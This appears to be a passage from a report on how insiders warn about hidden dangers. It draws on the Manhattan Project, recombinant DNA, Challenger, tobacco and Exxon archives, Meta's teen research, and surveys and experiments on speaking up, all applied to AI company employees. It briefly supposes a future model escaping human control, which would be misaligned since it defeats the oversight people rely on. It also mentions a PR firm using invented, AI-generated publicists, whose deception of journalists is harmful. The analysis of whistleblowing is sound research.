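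The restrictions continued after Japan's surrender. Nichols wrote to Szilard that "loose talk and speculation" endangered the nation and that the Espionage Act still applied. Szilard had offered the petition to the journal *Science*, but the army asked him to treat it as secret again and claimed that publishing it would breach his employment contract with the University of Chicago, so he had to tell the editors he could not release it. According to Szilard, the army's definition of "secret" included anything that might injure the prestige of a government activity. The petition contained no technical information and the bomb was already public knowledge, so officials were suppressing a general warning.

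The scientists did not change the decision to bomb Japan, but they went on to organise. Franck's committee formed the core of the group that founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which published the report in May 1946, after the army had removed several passages. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that some of the cuts had no technical justification. In one sentence that he could still read under the crossings-out, the committee had warned that early use might make other nations see the United States as a new Germany. When the report was published, the scientists were campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress approved later that year. They had many allies by then, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to that result.

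### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether some of the resulting microbes would be dangerous if they escaped. In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off some experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

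The eleven signers included James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the technique. They didn't need permission to publish, no secrecy law applied to them, and none of them had to resign or accuse an employer. The main deterrent was the opinion of other biologists, many of whom protested. Even so, researchers universally observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The signers gave up months of work in a competitive field, but so did their rivals, which must have made the sacrifice easier.

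In February 1975, Paul Berg and his co-organisers held a conference at Asilomar, California. The National Library of Medicine counted about 150 scientists there, and Time counted 134. The scientists agreed to let most experiments resume, with stricter precautions for those judged riskier, and the US National Institutes of Health issued official guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

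Critics objected to how the scientists had reached these decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, although the public would share the risk. The agenda covered laboratory safety but left out the ethics of altering human genes and the danger of biological weapons. The Soviet Union was then beginning a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to such weapons.

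Berg replied that the conference had only a few days to settle an urgent safety question, and that other issues could wait until they were closer and easier to assess. Lawyers and journalists also attended, so the meeting was not secret. His reply is a reasonable defence of the agenda, since a meeting of biologists could not have stopped the Soviet programme, but it is a weaker answer to Kennedy, because the people who judged the risk acceptable were largely the people who wanted to do the experiments.

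### Three nuclear engineers

Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh were middle managers in General Electric's nuclear division in San Jose, California, who had spent most of their working lives building and promoting nuclear power plants. In February 1976 they resigned together, called in the press and said they would campaign full time for a California referendum to restrict new reactors, Time reported. In his resignation letter, Minor described reactors and nuclear weapons as a serious danger to "all life on this planet".

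The engineers soon had a chance to add details to this general warning. Senator John Pastore, who had promoted nuclear power for two decades, invited them to testify before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Shortly before the hearing, Nader wrote in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* that a fourth engineer, who had just resigned from the federal nuclear regulator, would appear with them. Bridenbaugh later said that his doubts were mainly about the containment of General Electric's Mark I reactors, the type that melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

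Money was the obvious deterrent, since all three gave up well-paid jobs. They probably also gave up any prospect of another job with a reactor manufacturer, because the few that existed would not have welcomed them. Because they resigned together, General Electric could not easily portray any of them as a lone eccentric. The referendum campaign gave them allies and something to do next, but joining it made them easier to dismiss as partisans. Californians rejected the measure by about two to one, although state legislators had passed milder restrictions shortly before the vote. The three engineers were a small part of a large campaign, and nobody can isolate their effect on the vote or the legislation.

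### Missile defence

In 1985 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran President Reagan's "Star Wars" programme to defend against nuclear missiles, asked nine scientists to advise it on the computers that would direct a battle. It offered them $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). One of them was David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada who had long advised the US Navy. He resigned on 28 June, within weeks of joining, with eight short essays explaining why.

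In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas argued that the programme's software would never be trustworthy, partly because nobody could test it realistically before the attack it was meant to stop. He had not seen a damning test result, and though he held a secret clearance, his argument did not need any secrets. Any competent programmer could look for a flaw in it. His warning revealed no unpublished fact about the programme, yet it gave readers far more to examine than a statement of alarm would have.

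Parnas's argument quickly reached people in power. His letter and essays appear in a September 1985 White House staff file, the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)*. By December he was telling a congressional committee that the country could have no confidence in the software (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*). Other eminent scientists, including the physicist Hans Bethe, already opposed the programme.

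Parnas lost the consulting fee but kept his professorship. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* called him the first scientist hired by the organisation who was known to have quit. Some of his fellow panel members thought he had been hasty, because the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. That is a fair criticism, but he could not have stayed with a clear conscience. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he explained that he thought the public was being misled and that he did not want to take part.

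The remaining members disagreed with him. The Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that the necessary computing and software were within reach. The United States never built the system, so nobody will ever know whether the software would have worked. The system's enormous cost, the difficulty of making the weapons themselves and the end of the Cold War also counted against it.

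### The Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. In January 1985 he inspected boosters from the coldest launch yet and found that hot gas had blown past the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints. That July, in *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (1985), he warned the company's vice president of engineering that a seal might fail and that the result would be a "catastrophe of the highest order" (quoted in Letters of Note, *The result would be a catastrophe*, 2009). According to Boisjoly's account at the Online Ethics Center, his boss stamped the memo "company private", and very few people saw it. The memo did lead the company to set up a team to work on the seals.

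On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, the overnight forecast was 18 °F (−8 °C). Boisjoly's *Telecon Meeting* describes how he and other engineers pressed their managers not to launch below 53 °F (12 °C). The managers first recommended this to NASA, but gave way when NASA officials objected. Challenger broke apart just over a minute after lift-off the next day, killing all seven people on board.

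Boisjoly had told the people who could stop the launch, but all of them worked for the company or NASA and had a schedule to keep. Nobody outside knew enough to ask for a delay. Richard Cook, a NASA budget officer, had written a memo about the seals a week before Boisjoly's, based on conversations with engineers. After the accident, NASA officials testified that they had considered the seal erosion a serious engineering problem but never a threat to flight safety, the Los Angeles Times' *Shuttle Launch Was Warned About Cold* reported. Employees of both organisations had described the danger in writing six months before the accident, but the public saw neither document until after the crew had died.

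In February 1986, Boisjoly read his memo to the presidential commission investigating the accident. Morton Thiokol later told Congress that it was proud of the candour of the engineers who had testified, and named him among them. But according to Letters of Note, resentful colleagues shunned him and he was forced to lethe company. Everyone knew by then that he had been right, but this did not protect him. Being right may even have made his testimony more damaging to his colleagues, since it put their jobs and their company's contract at risk. In 1988, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joints.

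### Comparing the cases

| Case | Outside job options | Allies | Audience | Secrecy | Could the danger be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franck and Szilard | Good for senior scientists, worse for junior ones | Dozens of colleagues, but leading physicists disagreed | Officials who mostly wanted to use the bomb | Espionage Act | The arms race could only be predicted |
| Recombinant DNA | Secure research posts | Eleven prominent signers | Fellow biologists, who agreed to pause | None | Predicted only |
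| General Electric engineers | Probably poor in their own industry | One another and the antinuclear movement | Press, Congress and voters | Company confidentiality | Partly, but an accident was a prediction |
| Parnas | Kept his professorship | Eminent outside critics | Press and Congress | Clearance, but he needed no secrets | By argument, not by a test |
| Boisjoly | Poor | Fellow engineers | Managers with a launch schedule | Company-private memo | Yes, in part, from damaged seals |

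How much a warning asks of its audience may matter as much as how well the speaker can prove it. Boisjoly had physical evidence from a previous flight, but the launch went ahead. The biologists had only a conjecture about what new microbes might do, yet researchers everywhere put off the experiments named in their warning. The biologists were asking colleagues who respected them for a temporary pause that would leave everyone in the same relative position. Franck and Szilard, by contrast, wanted a government at war to hold back its most powerful weapon.

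Access to an audience mattered more than the number of people giving the warning. Szilard's petition had seventy signatures but was filed as secret, whereas Parnas, acting alone, reached a congressional committee within six months. Parnas was free to speak to the press, and Congress was already arguing about the programme. Szilard had no such audience because hardly anyone in Congress knew that the bomb existed.

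Parnas also found a way to speak despite secrecy, which AI researchers could sometimes use. If a danger follows from published methods, someone bound by a non-disclosure agreement can argue the case in detail without breaching the agreement. This would not have helped Boisjoly, whose case depended on what he had seen inside his employer's boosters, and it would not help an AI employee whose only evidence is an internal test.

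A secure job clearly made speaking less risky, as the theory of the individual decision predicts. Berg and Parnas kept their careers, while Boisjoly and the General Electric engineers lost their jobs. It is much less clear that security made anyone more willing to speak, because the three General Electric engineers resigned without that security and Teller stayed silent despite an international reputation. The five cases differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause.

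### Who is missing from the record

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the Manhattan Project in 1944 after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. Kirstein notes that officials threatened to arrest him if he discussed his objections, so he said he was leaving to rejoin his family in Europe. Anyone who believed that explanation would not have counted him as a dissenter. Historians know his real reason because he later became a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons, won the Nobel Peace Prize and wrote about why he had left. If an obscure technician had left for the same reason and given the same explanation, historians would probably not know that he had objected.

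Silence inside an organisation is even harder to find. Teller's reasons survive because he answered Szilard's request in writing, but most people who see a danger never receive such a request. The archives contain the names of the 70 people who signed Szilard's final petition but no list of colleagues who read it and decided not to sign, so nobody can calculate what share of the informed scientists spoke up.

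People also remember only some of those who did speak. A disaster makes the earlier warning famous, which is why so many people know about Boisjoly's memo. If Morton Thiokol had fixed the joint in 1985, the memo would be forgotten, like thousands of other engineering documents. Famous cases therefore probably make it seem that organisations ignore warnings more often than they do. They may also make it seem that the person warning is right more often than is true, since few people remember an engineer who predicted a failure that never came.

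Some of the bias instead makes speaking out look safer than it was, because an employee dismissed before anyone outside the company heard the complaint may have left no trace. With errors in both directions, five remembered cases can show that a particular obstacle exists, such as an official who holds back a petition, but not how common it is. Company files that courts have forced into the open can fill part of the gap, because the people who wrote them were addressing colleagues and did not expect historians to read them.

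## What company archives show about hidden risks

Lawsuits, leaks and archive research have made internal documents from several companies public. The largest collection comes from American cigarette makers. Smaller sets come from the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, and from Facebook, now Meta.

### Cigarettes

In January 1954, after experiments linked smoking to cancer in mice, the cigarette industry ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 American newspapers. *Jan. 4, 1954*, a note in the University of California's archive of tobacco documents, reproduces the text. The 14 sponsors said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They also promised to fund research through a new committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

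A year earlier, Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the published research for his employer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) quote his survey and dozens of later documents in *Decades of Deceit*. They represented Minnesota in its lawsuit against the industry, so they naturally chose damaging passages, but many of these need little interpretation. Three British scientists who toured the American industry in 1958 reported that everyone they met, with one exception, believed that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 another Reynolds scientist, Alan Rodgman, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

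The 1954 advertisement was one-sided, but scientists still disagreed at the time. By 1983 that was no longer true, yet R.J. Reynolds called the link between smoking and lung cancer "an open controversy" in an advertisement. A 1972 memo from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Unlike the salesman in Milgrom's model, cigarette companies could mislead their customers, because nobody outside the companies could check what their scientists thought.

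Some people inside the tobacco industry argued for candour. In 1964, Helmut Wakeham, head of research at Philip Morris, recommended that the company accept the US Surgeon General's finding that smoking caused lung cancer, at least for its own technical work, and try to fix the problem. In 1980, top management at British American Tobacco received a proposal to admit that smoking was addictive and could cause fatal diseases. According to Ciresi and colleagues, the company apparently rejected it because of "the severe constraint of the American legal position".

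A tobacco company that admitted the danger of smoking would have helped every smoker who sued it. In 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer for the industry, warned that evidence of what a company actually knew could prove a plaintiff's case and also support punitive damages, which courts award for reckless or wilful conduct. The companies paid only if a smoker could prove the case, and their own research was the best proof, so liability did not make them candid, although in theory it would.

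Lawyers therefore took charge of some of the science. Ciresi and colleagues describe "special projects" that industry lawyers, not the Council's scientific board, chose for funding. The board's chairman joked that the Council should be called the Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research. The industry put projects likely to produce helpful results through the Council and meant to publish them. Studies that might incriminate smoking became "lawyers' special projects", which the industry did not intend to publish and which the companies later claimed were confidential legal work.

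### How the tobacco files became public

Secrecy helped tobacco companies in court for decades. In 1960 R.J. Reynolds won a lawsuit brought by the family of a smoker named Lartigue, and the judge was sure the jury had not been convinced that smoking caused Lartigue's cancer. The company had Teague's survey in its files throughout the trial.

The first large breach came in 1994, when, as *The move to open* recounts, someone leaked confidential papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a cardiologist at the University of California, San Francisco. Glantz put them in the university library, the industry sued, and the university won. Lawyers for the American states later used the papers in their own cases.

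Minnesota sued the same year and concentrated on obtaining documents. The companies withheld a huge number of them under attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients confidential. The privilege does not cover advice sought in order to commit a crime or fraud, and the judge found enough initial evidence of fraud to apply that exception. He calculated that one lawyer spending five minutes on each disputed document would need more than six years, so the court ruled on whole categories instead. The industry appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused to block the release of tens of thousands of documents. A month later, in May 1998, the companies settled for more than $6 billion. By then they had handed over about 35 million pages.

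That settlement and another with 46 states later that year led to the release of about 70 million pages in all, according to *Open doorway to truth* (Hurt, Ebbert and colleagues, 2009). In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler reached conclusions close to Minnesota's after a separate trial. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes her finding that lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake". According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*, she ordered the companies to keep publishing documents from smoking lawsuits for another 15 years.

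The tobacco companies kept quiet for forty years because they feared lawsuits. Lawsuits eventually forced them to open their files, but too late to help a smoker who developed cancer in 1970.

### ExxonMobil's climate projections

Exxon's scientists published much of their climate research, so the company did not simply hide what it knew. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers. Seven memos and five papers from 1977 to 2003 together contained 16 projections of global temperature. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, mostly with academic partners.

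Supran and colleagues compared the rate of warming in each projection with the rate that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero, meaning that chance or the projection's stated uncertainty could explain the gap. Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) passed. A second test allowed for wrong guesses about future emissions by measuring warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, and 12 of the 16 passed. Some projections were high, middle and low versions of the same forecast. If each graph or table counts only once, ten of 12 (83 per cent) pass the first test and nine of 12 pass the second. The study's headline range of 63 to 83 per cent comes from these different ways of counting.

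A vague projection passes the test more easily, because wide error bars are hard to contradict. The study also used a skill score, on which 100 per cent is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. Exxon's projections averaged 67 per cent, and 18 academic and government projections averaged 69 per cent, so the company knew about as much as academic and government scientists did.

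Exxon's public statements were very different from its internal research. A 1988 internal memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. A 1982 Exxon projection, in a briefing marked as proprietary, implied that the world would be 1.3 °C warmer with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air than with 450. In 2015 the chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how much difference there would be between those two levels, because the models "simply are not that good".

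ExxonMobil says that people who claim "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusions, and that its understanding developed along with that of the wider scientific community. In 2019 it won a case in which New York State accused it of misleading investors, though that case concerned how it accounted for the future cost of climate rules. The study supports part of the company's answer, since the most accurate projection appeared in a peer-reviewed publication in 1985, where any climate scientist could read it. Tillerson may also never have seen the 1982 briefing, which came 33 years before his remark. But none of this explains why the company told the public that the science was too uncertain to act on when its own scientists had not said so.

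The study states that two of its three authors had advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell the companies' shares. Those ties matter little for the temperature calculations, which anyone can repeat, but they matter more for the choice of which public statements to compare with those calculations.

An employee who leaked the 1982 briefing at the time would have told climate scientists little new. The leak would still have been valuable because it would have shown voters and investors that the company did not believe its own message.

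### Facebook's research on teenagers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to US regulators, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. On one slide from 2019, company researchers had written that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

Facebook objected that the newspaper had misread the research. The figure covered only girls who already had body-image problems, and some of the studies included as few as 40 teenagers. The researchers had asked about 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety. For all of them except body image, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram made it better than worse.

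This is a good objection to the headline figure, and surveys that ask teenagers how an app affects them cannot establish its real effects. But Facebook had kept the studies private, so outsiders could not debate the figure until Haugen leaked them. The company then published two of the slide decks with its own comments.

More documents came out in court. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta turned down internal proposals to study its effects on teenagers and set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to worsening mental health. In August 2026, lawyers for 29 states told a court that Meta had covered up research showing that Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of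 hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) reported that one internal document described teenagers as "hooked".

Eight days after those reports, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The settlement ended the trial, so the court never decided whether the states had read the documents correctly. In a separate case, a Los Angeles jury had already found against Meta, and the company appealed that verdict in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

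### How funding affects findings

Companies can also influence what outside scientists say. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covers 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75.

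Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year of publication and peer-review status. Only the authors' ties to the tobacco industry predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 16 to 477, because so few reviews broke the pattern. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that reviewers with industry ties were 88 times more likely to find passive smoking harmless, which is a common misreading of an odds ratio. They were about seven times as likely, since 94 per cent of reviews by authors with industry ties reached that conclusion, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

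The study can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write. The result for readers was much the same either way, especially since three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding.

The sugar industry used this method before the Frank Statement. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the industry set up a foundation in 1943 to fund research that supported its position, and that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director in 1954.

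### Methods that recur

The tobacco companies kept unwelcome research internal, routed it through lawyers, funded research that would sustain doubt and stopped studies that might find harm. In 1984, for example, Philip Morris closed the laboratory where Victor DeNoble had found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. A confidentiality agreement kept DeNoble quiet until 1994, when the company released him from it under pressure from Congress.

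No other company discussed here used all four methods so clearly. Exxon let its scientists publish, but it helped fund the Cato Institute, a think tank that cast doubt on global warming. The documents in the Meta case suggest that the company kept findings internal and turned down new studies, though it had funded substantial research on teenagers.

Outsiders can discover some of these methods more easily than others. An insider can leak a report, and a judge can overrule a lawyer's claim of privilege. But if a company never ran a study, outsiders can find at most a rejected proposal for it.

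### The comparison with AI

Cigarette companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas AI executives often say publicly that theirs is. The comparison therefore fails for general warnings, but it may still hold for specific disclosures. An executive who warns that AI could cause a catastrophe can also withhold an alarming test of the company's latest model. This kind of silence is harder to expose because it does not contradict the warning. The tobacco memos were devastating because they contradicted the advertisements. A withheld AI test result would do similar damage only if it disproved a specific claim by the company, such as that the model had passed.

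A public warning can protect the company that gives it. Once cigarette packets carried health warnings, tobacco companies began to argue in court that the dangers were "common knowledge" and that smokers had freely accepted them. An AI company sued after a disaster might likewise point to its executives' speeches and argue that everyone knew the risk.

The science of AI risk is also less settled than that of smoking or climate change. Epidemiologists could count deaths from lung cancer, and Supran and colleagues could compare Exxon's projections with decades of temperature readings. An AI researcher who predicts that a future model will escape human control may be wrong, so a worried email in a company's files would be weak evidence that the company knew of a danger. A record of what a model did in a test would be much stronger evidence.

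The legal pressure that silenced cigarette companies could easily arise in AI. If courts award larger damages against developers that knew about a flaw, the developers' lawyers will want fewer people to write about flaws. Some AI companies already limit what their researchers may publish. But AI researchers can change employers more easily than tobacco chemists could, and many are used to publishing, so their companies may find it harder to keep a secret for decades.

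### Whose files stay closed

Companies rarely open their files unless somebody sues them, and people mostly sue after serious harm. By the end of 2007, British American Tobacco had faced 3,329 lawsuits. Japan Tobacco had faced 24 by May 2008, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*, and it was not part of the 1998 settlement that made its rivals publish their documents. Researchers therefore know far less about Japan Tobacco, but that doesn't mean it had less to hide.

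A leak gives a much smaller sample. *Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) uses 24 leaked documents to examine the recent research practices of Philip Morris International, which says it conducts "transparent science".

Even the tobacco archive has gaps. Companies destroyed some documents, so histories based on the rest probably understate what happened, as *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* points out. They still withhold others as privileged or confidential. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, a study of the industry's dealings with a scientific committee, cautions that documents alone can't prove that the companies' efforts changed the outcome.

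The archives also contain almost nothing about companies that found a danger and announced it promptly, because nobody had a reason to search those companies' files for a cover-up. Researchers therefore can't calculate how often companies conceal what they find. Later archives may be less revealing too, because executives who followed the tobacco trials learned that a candid memo can end up in court.

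## Surveys and experiments on speaking up

People who notice a danger and tell nobody rarely show up in court records, so researchers can learn about them only by asking them, or by putting volunteers in a situation that calls for a report and watching what they do. Asking is cheaper, but in one experiment that used both methods, people's answers predicted behaviour very poorly.

### What AI employees say

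*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that 82 per cent of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. This figure is too weak to support any conclusion about safety. The survey question covered capability and accuracy as well as safety, so a worker who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count. The figure also comes from Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) found that the firm had pitched stories to journalists under the names of invented publicists. Its founder said the names came with email accounts the firm had bought as a temporary measure, according to Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026).

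The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Anyone who works for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The questions cover which concerns employees could raise, how their company evaluates those concerns, which channels exist and what stops people from speaking up. Employees can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI intends to publish a report on the results.

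An anonymous survey needs a way to check that respondents work at AI companies. AIWI relies partly on how it recruits people. It also asks about trivial details that only an insider should know, and removes answers that conflict with one another. A recent former employee could probably still pass. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but its listed checks include metadata on how people complete the survey. The employees who most fear exposure are the most likely to notice this inconsistency.

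Even if every respondent is genuine, the results depend on who chooses to answer. Suppose 5,000 employees receive a survey and 500 of them have kept quiet about a safety concern. If 20 per cent of those 500 reply, because the subject matters to them, but only 4 per cent of the others do, the survey collects 100 replies from people who kept quiet and 180 from people who didn't. The share who kept quiet would appear to be 36 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. But if the people who kept quiet are frightened and only 1 per cent of them reply, the same survey would give a figure below 3 per cent. Researchers can correct for this only if they know how the people who replied differ from those who didn't.

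Interviews have the same weakness, although they can bring out details that a questionnaire would miss. In 2025, some current and former AI employees told campaigners that they did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One expected subtle, indirect consequences for using an official channel and thought dismissal less likely. A law against retaliation would help this person less than it would help someone who fears being fired, because it is hard to prove that a missed promotion was a punishment. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that workers at leading AI companies had earlier described serious worries about safety to people preparing a government-commissioned report.

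AIWI has also published an account of six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports from frontier AI and large technology companies. Like the historical cases, it leaves out colleagues who had the same knowledge and said nothing.

Public letters offer a rough check on what employees say they fear, because some signatories give their names and others stay anonymous. On 28 July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were anonymous, so about three-quarters had given their names. But the letter was a general warning that senior executives had also signed, so signing it by name is weak evidence that an employee would reveal a test result those executives would rather keep private.

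The number of people with a warning to give is also easy to overestimate. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* covers nearly 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. They worried more about everyday problems with how people use AI. Malicious use, for example, made up 10.6 per cent of the concerns they mentioned. Staff at frontier companies, who see unreleased models, may think differently from AI researchers in general. Still, a researcher who never mentions human extinction may simply consider it unlikely. To measure silence, survey designers have to ask people whether they have a concern before asking whether they voiced it.

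Employees can be afraid to speak even when they have no equity to lose. In 2013, the union that represented Canadian federal scientists surveyed its members while the government tightly controlled their contact with journalists. Most respondents said they could not speak freely to the media about their work, and most expected censure or retaliation if they publicly criticised a decision that could harm public health or the environment. Scientists with grievances were probably overrepresented, because the union was campaigning against the restrictions and most of the scientists it invited did not reply. However, unlike the organisers of most open, anonymous surveys, the union knew how many people it had invited.

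### What people predict and what they do

An experiment at VU University in Amsterdam, published in 2012, gave 149 students a chance to report a researcher who seemed to be planning something harmful. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then said that he and an Italian colleague had kept six people in Rome in complete isolation, unable to see or hear anything. He said that all six had panicked and some had hallucinated, and that two had asked to stop, but he and his colleague had refused because stopping would have spoiled the data.

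The experimenter said he now wanted to repeat the study on students, whose brains might be more sensitive, and that a university committee was deciding whether to let him. He had invented all of this. He asked the student to write a statement persuading the friends they had named to take part. The statement had to be enthusiastic, use at least two words from a list that included "exciting" and "superb", and leave out the harmful effects. He also suggested that the student might get more paid work of this kind.

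He left the student alone for three minutes to think. Then he took them to a second room with a computer, a mailbox and the committee's forms, and left again for seven minutes. A student who thought the study was unethical could fill in a form anonymously and put it in the mailbox.

The researchers described the same situation to 138 other students at the university. They asked these students what they would do and what an average student there would do.

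| | Wrote the statement | Refused | Reported the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 149 students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What 138 others predicted for themselves | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What those 138 predicted for an average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

One group of students made the predictions and another faced the choice, so the experiment can't show that any particular student misjudged how they would act. But the gap is far too large to be chance. With 149 participants, the true share who would report in this situation is probably between 6 and 15 per cent, far below the 64.5 per cent predicted.

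Only 14 students reported the study, and nine of them had first written the statement as instructed, so the experimenter would have thought they were willing to help. A manager could make the same mistake about a team, because some of the people who seemed happy to go along may have used the hotline.

Fear of punishment explains little of the students' silence. The form was anonymous, and the experimenter had no obvious power over their careers, though he had hinted at future payments. Perhaps the students found it hard to defy someone in authority with only a few minutes to think, or assumed that the committee would reject the study without their help. If so, an AI company could set up a fully anonymous hotline and still receive few reports. Unlike these students, however, AI employees know the subject, have weeks or months to decide, and can talk to colleagues first.

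The 14 students who reported did not differ significantly from the rest on any of six personality traits. This may mean that the situation mattered more than character, but with such a small group, the researchers could have detected only a large difference.

Two of the same researchers had found much more defiance in an earlier experiment, *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010). They told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to a man each time he failed a trial. Thirty per cent followed the commands, but most refused at some point. Refusing is easier than reporting, and these participants were insulting a particular person, whereas the people at risk in the isolation study were students who had not yet agreed to take part. The rate in one laboratory therefore cannot be used to estimate the rate at an AI company, where employees who see a flaw in a model may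 not know whom it will hurt.

If a company asks its staff whether they would report a dangerous test result, it should put little weight on the answers. It would learn more by asking what they did the last time they had a concern, though people may misremember or be embarrassed to admit that they did nothing.

### Reasons for speaking

People also misjudge what makes others speak up. Chicago Booth Review describes two studies by the psychologists Dungan, Young and Waytz. In the second, the researchers polled 150 people from many professions, telling them only that it was a workplace survey so that nobody would try to look moral. Concern for others and loyalty were the two main factors connected with whistleblowing. Participants underestimated both and expected features of the organisation to matter much more than they appeared to.

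Employees who blame a poor reporting system for their silence may therefore be giving the explanation that sounds most reasonable, whatever their real motive. Silence could also explain the link with loyalty, because people who kept quiet may later describe themselves as loyal.

Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) treat the decision to speak up as a conflict between fairness and loyalty. Loyal AI employees may see no conflict if they believe their silence protects the public. Appealing to their concern for others could then make them even less likely to speak up.

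Some obstacles are more practical. The Psychologist, in a digest of a 2012 study of how employees react to perceived wrongdoing, notes that organisations tend to focus on protecting people after they report. They could do more beforehand by explaining what counts as sufficient evidence, discouraging colleagues from dismissing a worry and convincing employees that they have some influence. Explaining what counts as sufficient evidence may be especially useful in AI, where a worrying result often has several explanations. A company could specify before a test which results its staff must report, so nobody has to argue afterwards about whether the evidence is strong enough.

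### Rewards, orders and fines

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, set up small imitation firms in a laboratory. Each firm had three members, and six other participants played the public. A manager could break the law in a way that made money for the firm's members at the public's expense. An employee could then report the manager, who would automatically pay a penalty. In some versions the employee lost money by reporting, and in others a reward more than covered the loss. The rewards significantly increased reporting.

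In this experiment, as in an AI company, employees gained from the misconduct they could report. In a similar experiment, Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that insiders harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than those who profited or were unaffected. AI employees whose shares gain value with each successful release are mostly in the group that profits.

Equity can encourage one kind of report and discourage another. In an experiment that Butler and colleagues review, sharing profits with employees appeared to make them more willing to report colleagues who shirked. Shirking costs everyone else money, but a public warning about the company's product may too, so employees who own shares have a reason not to give one.

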